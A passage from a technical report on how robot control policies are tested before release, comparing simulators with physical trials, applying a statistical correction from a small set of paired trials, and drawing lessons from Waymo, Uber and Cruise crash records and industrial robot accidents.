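| Appearance (lighting, contrast, blur) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Object layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Object to pick up | 0.5 | Not tested | 0.7 |

No simulator matched the physical trials best for every type of change. VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the physical trials when the wording changed, but its ranking was uncorrelated with the physical one when appearance changed. The individual figures are uncertain because a random ordering of five policies would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and each policy had only five physical runs per task and type of change.

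The study also compared how much each change hurt performance. On the physical robot, a new object hurt it most and a change in appearance hurt it least. All four changes ranked in the same order in REALM, but in VLA-Arena a change in layout hurt performance most. A developer who used VLA-Arena to decide which cells needed physical trials would have run too many trials on layout and too few on new objects.

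This study groups lighting with blur, so it gives no separate figure for lighting. It also doesn't isolate sensor noise. The factory would have to measure the effects of both on its own cameras. Lighting is difficult to test physically because daylight from windows changes the light level in a workshop, whereas a simulator can set it exactly.

Simulators are more clearly weak at reproducing contact. In *X2Real*, the correlation between simulated and physical success was 0.96 on general tasks, but fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. Jangir and colleagues say simulators still reproduce plugging in a charger poorly, and in one of the Veo videos an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) tested π0 on eight tasks, such as closing a microwave and grasping a bag, with five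 trials each. π0 averaged 75% success on the robot. In simulation, it averaged 10% with human-made versions of the objects and 37.5% after software had improved their physics. It grasped the real box in every trial but never managed to grasp the simulated one. The hand-over arm's weak-gripper cells depend on contact and friction, so they should be among the first that the factory repeats on hardware.

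Tuning can improve agreement between simulated and physical results. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) cites a navigation study in which the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.84 after researchers tuned the simulator. *Practical Recipe* instead trained the policies briefly on demonstrations from REALM, which raised the average ρ from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best, and with 20 the simulator became worse at predicting which changes harmed performance most. This approach is useful for choosing between policies but not for a release gate, because the policy that passes has had extra training and is not the one that ships.

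### Correcting simulated results with a few physical trials

A developer can also leave the simulator as it is, measure its error on a small sample and correct for it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this with a method called SureSim, which is based on a statistical technique known as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

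physical success rate = average simulated result + average of (physical − simulated) over the paired trials

Suppose the factory wants the hand-over arm's success rate across the whole matrix:

1. It draws 100 scenarios at random and runs each one in simulation and on the arm. The simulated arm succeeds in 92 and the physical arm in 84. They disagree in ten scenarios, nine where only the simulated arm succeeded and one where only the physical arm did.
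2. The average difference is (1 − 9) / 100, or −8 percentage points.
3. It draws another 2,000 scenarios and runs them only in simulation, where the arm succeeds in 93%. The corrected estimate is 93 − 8 = 85%.
4. The variance of the differences is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936, and the variance of the simulated results is 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.0651. The standard error is √(0.0936/100 + 0.0651/2,000) = 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 91%.

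Without the correction, the 2,000 simulated episodes would give an interval of 92% to 94%, and the factory would wrongly conclude that the arm exceeds 90%. The 100 physical trials alone would give 77% to 91%. It would take about 139 physical trials alone to get an interval as narrow as the corrected one, so using the simulator reduces the number of physical trials by 28%. More simulated episodes would barely narrow the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

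This example uses the normal approximation, while SureSim uses a more cautious method that is valid for any number of trials. In its tests, a physical arm picked up and placed various objects, with 60 paired trials per evaluation. SureSim saved just over 25% of the physical trials for a policy whose simulated and physical scores had a correlation of 0.72, and just over 20% for π0, whose correlation was 0.59. Without one difficult starting position, π0's correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly predicted that this position was hard, but it could not predict the smaller differences between the others.

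The interval is valid only if the paired scenarios are drawn at random from the same population as the rest. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the same correction to fine manipulation, selects its physical trials this way. SureSim's experiment met the condition only approximately, because it used about 120 physical objects, mostly toy food, and took its additional simulated objects from a separate online collection.

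The correction also works much better for task success than for rare collisions. If neither arm collides in 100 paired trials, the measured difference is zero, but by the rule of three the physical arm could still collide in up to 3% of scenarios. A single correction for the whole matrix also can't show that each of the 36 cells meets its own limit.

### How to run the physical trials

Physical trials are a useful check only if the testers don't influence the outcome. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised 612 comparisons of seven policies on physical robots at seven universities. The tester sets up a scene and a task, and a server chooses two policies at random without revealing which they are. The tester runs each in turn from closely matched starting positions, scores each from 0 to 100, states a preference and explains it in writing. Random assignment keeps one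 policy from always running first, when the motor may be cooler or the daylight better. Because the names are hidden, testers can't score a favourite more generously.

To check the ranking, the testers also scored the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The paired comparisons matched the full ranking better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. But this result favours the paired method, because its data came from the same scenes as the full ranking. The method also suits ranking better than release gating. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to vary one condition at a time, as a scenario matrix does, when each tester chooses the scene.

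Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended the approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. To measure how well physical results agree with one another, they repeatedly split the sites into two random halves and compared the rankings. On two of the robots, the halves agreed about 85% of the time on which of two systems was better. On a third, a low-cost arm, they agreed only 59% of the time, little better than chance. No simulator could reliably match physical rankings that vary this much, so a developer should repeat some physical trials before blaming the simulator for a poor match.

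A second part of the study, with fixed tasks and 25 trials of each, shows why it is useful to record where a run fails. Two policies struggled to close a laptop. One began to lower the lid in all 25 trials but got stuck before halfway in 24. The other nearly closed it in 24 but fully closed it in only 7. A developer would need different repairs for these two policies. The testers also stopped two evaluations for safety reasons, one after a single trial and one after nine, and scored the remaining trials as zero. Scoring them as zero is reasonable for a ranking, but a release gate should report safety stops separately because they may be the most important result.

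A trial can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In Lorite-Mora's laboratory, a flight script once ended without an error although the drone had never taken off. In another trial, the system recorded a drone sitting on the ground for 48 seconds because the drone's emergency stop was still active. Lorite-Mora's software now checks the setup before each trial and the recording afterwards. Including the trials it rejected would have raised the measured error in one condition by 7%. The factory could also check the recording of each weak-gripper episode to confirm that the gripper was weakened.

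When physical trials are scarce, the tester can choose the most informative ones. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this with at most 100 trials, varying camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Trials chosen this way aren't a random sample, so the factory couldn't use them in the simple correction above.

### A 96% success rate on car production lines

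*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on 10 November. In a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid took metal brackets from bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. Google reported a success rate of 96%. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, the company did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long the task took or how fast the line moved.

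The uncertainty in a 96% success rate depends heavily on the number of trials. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50, the 95% interval runs from 86% to 99.5%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the interval is 94.6% to 97.1%. A buyer would also need to know what counted as one success. If it was a single bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). The failures could be brackets left in the bin, which a factory can tolerate, but they could also be brackets in the wrong slot, which could send the wrong part to the line, or the arm hitting something, which could injure someone.

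The 96% rate also applies only to that task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the same model closed a toolbox lid 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. The 96% is still valuable evidence because it comes from working production lines, and few robot policies have evidence of that kind. To make a release decision, the factory would need the same figure broken down by condition and a description of the failures.

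### What physical trials can't cover

Nguyen and colleagues employed up to 30 full-time operators and completed 5,699 comparisons, or about 11,400 runs, in 41 days. At that pace, the 30,000 collision-free episodes needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 collision in 10,000 episodes would take about three and a half months.

More operators would not help with the most dangerous cells, because no one can run those with real people. Choromanski and colleagues looked for such dangers in their video simulator. Told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot moved towards the block and touched a person's hand. They recreated the scene with props instead of a person, and the physical robot made the same unsafe movement. This is good evidence that a danger in the video can be real. But they describe such physical checks only for scenes where the video had already shown unsafe behaviour,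 so the results don't show how often the simulator misses a danger. It could easily miss some, since contact is one of the things it simulates worst.

Test dummies and stopping tests address part of the problem, but how the arm and a startled worker react to each other has been tested only in simulation. Lorite-Mora's software lists the conditions that have only simulated evidence, and a similar list in the factory's safety case would include the three cells in which the worker reaches into the arm's path.

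## Evidence from deployed fleets and accident investigations

A robot's record in service shows whether tests before release correctly predicted its behavior. Driverless cars have the best public data of any robot. Companies run scenario tests on new software versions before releasing them, US operators must report crashes to the government, and Waymo, the largest operator, also publishes its mileage. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the tests.

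### How far the comparison with cars goes

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021, even for minor damage. No similar requirement exists for robot arms or humanoids. Automated vehicles can also be compared with human drivers, because governments already count human drivers' crashes and miles. Robots that hand objects to people have no such baseline, because nobody tracks how many injuries workers cause each other per million hand-overs.

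Other differences between cars and robots limit the comparison. A car should never touch anything, while an arm has to grip objects and pass them to people. A car can usually stop without falling over, unlike a humanoid. The cars in a fleet are nearly identical, but two arms of the same model may have different grippers, parts and safeguards. Waymo's published tests also cover software with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning, so they provide little evidence about a VLA that turns images directly into movements. The record is therefore better evidence about a way of managing releases than about robot policies in general.

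### Waymo's release criteria

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release:

- Three concern design: system hazards, cybersecurity, and whether the system meets its written requirements.
- Six concern driving: collision-avoidance tests, the predicted collision rate, improper stops, traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries.
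- Three concern known problems: the worst plausible harm from each software bug, the handling of open risks, and monitoring of the cars in service.

At Waymo, each criterion has an owner, who reports on the candidate release. A committee of senior staff uses the reports to make a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release it. The board approves targets before the review, but Waymo does not publish them. A single event can block a release, and has done so, but Favarò and colleagues write that "no criterion dominates the others". The scenario tests are therefore one input to a judgement, and there is no published rule that failing them always stops a release.

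The board also decides how a release goes into service. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, deploy the new version to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. The factory's safety engineer can similarly restrict the hand-over arm by narrowing its operational design domain.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, reports that developers struggle to define "safe enough" and found no generally effective solution. It concludes that deciding whether the evidence is sufficient is a more fundamental problem than producing more of it.

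### The collision-avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the test suite that Waymo used before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each of the suite's more than 13,000 scenarios, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to respond. The suite leaves out sensor failures, which Waymo tests separately.

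Waymo chose the scenarios in four steps:

1. Engineers combined types of road user, road features and manoeuvres, then removed combinations that lay outside the ODD or could not lead to a conflict.
2. They checked the list against crash databases and recordings of human drivers' crashes and near-misses.
3. They took the suite from Waymo's earlier service in suburban Chandler and used driving data to find what the denser cities would add. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so they added people who break out of a crowd into the road. In another new scenario, someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.
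4. They avoided filling the suite with scenarios that an attentive driver would always or never escape, because these can't separate good driving from bad.

The pass rule compares the car with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. NIEON's reaction time comes from recordings of real drivers, who respond later when a danger develops more gradually. The simulation is run with NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and the best outcome is used. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in which another road user caused the conflict, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

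The scenarios fall into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, the car must have no more collisions than NIEON, and no more that are likely to cause serious injury. It must also meet both limits across all vehicle conflicts combined, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists combined. NIEON reacts faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the standard stricter for them.

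A relative rule solves the hand-over arm matrix's problem with impossible cells. If nobody could avoid a collision, both the car and NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, fail, and the scenario doesn't block the release. But successes can offset failures within a group of scenarios. Suppose NIEON collides in 40 of 400 scenarios and the car collides in 38. The car passes, even if NIEON avoided a collision in all 38 of the scenarios the car failed.

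Waymo runs the whole suite in simulation and repeats about 70 scenarios on a test track, using mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as occur on the track. This is a sensible check that the simulator doesn't underestimate collisions, but it covers only collisions with mannequins, so it provides less evidence about simulated crashes between two vehicles.

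### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, excluding freeways. The table gives the number of crashes expected at the human rate and the number that occurred. Both are derived from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

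| Outcome | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers the first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%, and did not do significantly worse in any type of crash.

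*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, a separate comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the US, reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. With only 64 crashes, the statistical uncertainty spans reductions of roughly 59% to 75%. The result varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Injury crashes were 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

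The size of the benefit depends on several choices in the analysis. For example, Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The other two outcomes in the table are not corrected this way.

Empty cars also affect injury rates, because crashes involving them have fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the main comparison and 66% of comparable human ones. The figure for occupied driverless cars was 44%, so occupancy explained about 42% of the gap. Jang compared injuries per crash, not crashes per mile, so this doesn't mean that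 42% of Waymo's safety benefit disappears. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is similar.

The federal data are easy to misread in other ways. Waymo's reports list no operator for a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, listed a remote operator. Counting only reports with no operator therefore gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company for 2021 to 2024. Companies also write their own crash descriptions. Among crashes where a separate field named a police agency, Jang's rating treated 46% as too minor to report because the descriptions never mentioned the police.

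None of these problems is large enough to explain the whole difference. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service causes fewer injuries per mile than human driving in the same places. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone, which fits RAND's estimate of the mileage needed.

### What the record says about the gate

A low crash rate reflects Waymo's other safety measures as well as its tests. The company chooses where its cars drive, maps the streets, expands gradually and watches for problems after each release. When a car's software is uncertain about a scene, it can request information from a remote worker. If some poor release candidates passed the collision-avoidance tests, these measures could still keep the crash rate low.

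The record also combines every software version, so a faulty release that wrongly passed the gate could go unnoticed in the published total. If such a release doubled the rate of injury crashes and drove 5 million miles before Waymo withdrew it, it would add three or four crashes to the 183 and raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles.

To judge a release gate, researchers would need each release's gate results and its later crash record. Releases that failed the gate would still have no crash record, because companies don't put them on the road. A company could still publish its predicted collision rate for each version and compare it with the observed rate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring that checks whether a released car meets the metrics behind its approval, so Waymo probably has much of this information.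 It could learn more by randomly assigning the old and new versions to cars during a gradual rollout, so that both groups share the same streets, weather and remote support.

Most other operators don't even publish their mileage. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes the IIHS's warning that current data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

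### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Accident investigations show how a particular failure got past a company's checks, but they can't establish how often such failures happen. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel, so Uber had released the car for supervised testing rather than driverless service.

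The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Uber's test car detected the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to consider pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk.

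Uber made the error worse by programming the car to wait one second after it detected an imminent collision, a delay meant to prevent needless emergency braking. When the delay ended, the car was 0.2 seconds from hitting Herzberg. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during automated driving. It relied on the operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone.

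Uber's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The tests probably omitted this case too, or judged it wrongly, because engineers usually derive tests from the same requirements as the design. Uber deliberately chose the braking delay and accepted its risk, assuming that the operator would compensate. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors. A better scenario suite could have revealed the missing crossing case, but addressing the braking delay required someone to question the assumption about the operator.

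### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's recall report to NHTSA says the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed where it was. In a separate review for the company, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. A side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

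The rule of pulling over after a minor collision failed when someone was under the car, though it is a reasonable rule because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Cruise never published its full test suite, but it most likely didn't include a situation this unusual. Such situations are easy to leave out by accident, because a test that ends at first contact doesn't record what the robot does next. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, as described by Kusano and colleagues, have a related gap because they exclude later conflicts with other vehicles. The factory should let an episode continue after the hand-over arm touches someone, and record whether the arm stays still, backs away or keeps pushing.

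Ordinary driving would have been a poor way to find this fault. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then, which gives a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such event. Cruise's crash rate in San Francisco was a simpler warning sign, as it was already higher than Waymo's according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), but that comparison covered only about 750,000 of Cruise's driverless miles and would not have pointed to this fault.

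### Waymo and school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving round such a bus. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December and told NHTSA that it had updated every affected car by 17 November.

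On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether Waymo's software update had fixed the school bus problem. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update.

Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the cars slowed or stopped before passing the buses. Evidently they responded to something and then wrongly continued. Waymo's tests probably included this situation, since school buses are common and compliance with traffic rules is one of the company's release criteria. If so, the tests may have judged it wrongly. For example, an oracle that marks the test as passed as soon as the car stops would miss a car that sets off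 again too early.

Waymo certainly knew about the situation by the time of the update. It kept its service running and presumably judged the update good enough. If the update passed Waymo's tests and its cars still drove past school buses for the same reason, this would be the clearest public example of a false pass. NHTSA has not reached that conclusion or published the number of incidents, and the period after the update was much longer than the school weeks before it. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

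Waymo's crash statistics don't include cases where a vehicle illegally drives past a school bus without hitting anyone. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough should also involve regulatory, legal and ethical questions. Parents, for example, would hardly accept school bus violations just because intersections had become safer.

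In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before impact, and its model estimated that an attentive driver would have hit the child at about 14. Waymo's test suite had included pedestrians emerging from behind double-parked vehicles since at least 2022, and the car did well by the suite's pass rule. But that rule compares reactions to a sudden danger, and a careful driver might already have slowed down outside a school. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough.

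### Arms, warehouse robots, delivery robots and humanoids

No public data connect any robot's results at a release gate to its later incident rate, and most robots have no reliable incident rate.

Official records describe serious accidents with industrial robots. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related workplace deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In many cases the robot hit someone who was maintaining it. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched employers' reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones. The stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures, while the mobile ones mostly broke legs and feet.

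These counts can help in choosing scenarios for a matrix. They suggest, for instance, that the factory should test what the hand-over arm does when a technician is inside its reach, which none of the 36 cells in the factory's matrix covers. But the counts don't include the hours the robots worked, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Most of the machines also followed fixed programs, so the records are weak evidence about learned policies.

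Warehouse injury rates are also hard to interpret because they include harm that a test of the robot's movements would not detect. The news organisation Reveal found in 2020 that serious injuries were about 50% more common in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its others. The robots brought shelves to the workers, who then had to pick items faster, and many of the injuries came from that pace rather than from contact with a robot.

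Pavement delivery robots fall outside NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which covers motor vehicles. Their public record consists mainly of local news and short field studies, such as the twelve hours of observation in San José. There is even less public evidence on humanoids. In 2025, videos showed one humanoid thrashing while it hung from a frame and another lurching towards a crowd at a festival. That November, a former safety chief at the robot maker Figure claimed in a lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The company rejected the allegations. Such cases show what a test should include, but without counts of robots or working hours, they can't show whether one humanoid is safer than another.

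### Turning incidents into scenarios

An incident is useful to a test suite because it happened, so nobody has to argue that it is realistic. A developer who wants to turn one into scenarios could proceed like this:

1. Reconstruct the incident from the robot's recordings.
2. Run the old policy in the reconstruction and check that it fails. If it doesn't, the simulation has left out something that mattered, and a pass by the new policy would mean little.
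3. Vary the details, such as speeds, distances and lighting, to produce a family of scenarios.
4. Keep some of the family away from the team that trains the policy, and use those for the release decision.

The last two steps guard against a fix that works only for the original event. After the Tempe crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through newer software and told the NTSB that the car would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time. The improvement on that recording doesn't show that the car would also have recognised someone with a pram, or someone in the rain.

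Incidents without injuries can also reveal missing scenarios. Waymo reviewed 419 collisions from simulations of what its cars might have done if a human driver had not taken control during test drives. Kusano and colleagues found that the suite had no matching scenario for 106 of them (25%) and added new ones. In 46 of the 106 (43%), a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. ANYbotics also had simulated tests built for failures it had met in the field.

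Kusano and colleagues say that their suite converges on a representative set of scenarios. One review can't establish this, because convergence is a trend across reviews. The claim would be much stronger if the share of events that match no scenario in the suite fell from 25% to 10% and then 3% in later reviews of similar driving. A move to a new city could raise the share again.

A developer can also use the incidents already collected to estimate how often new causes will appear. The Good–Turing method, which statisticians use to estimate unseen species, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose the factory records 40 near-misses with the hand-over arm, and 10 of them have a cause that appears only once. The chance that the next near-miss has a new cause is then about 10 / 40, or 25%. Adding scenarios for all 40 does not lower this figure,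 because it concerns causes that nobody has recorded yet.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineer sorts the causes, and it assumes the work stays the same. It also covers only incidents that someone notices. Schools recorded the violations in Austin, although no crash had drawn attention to them. If the factory's arm records only collisions, its data will omit workers who learn to snatch a hand away in time, and the matrix needs that scenario.
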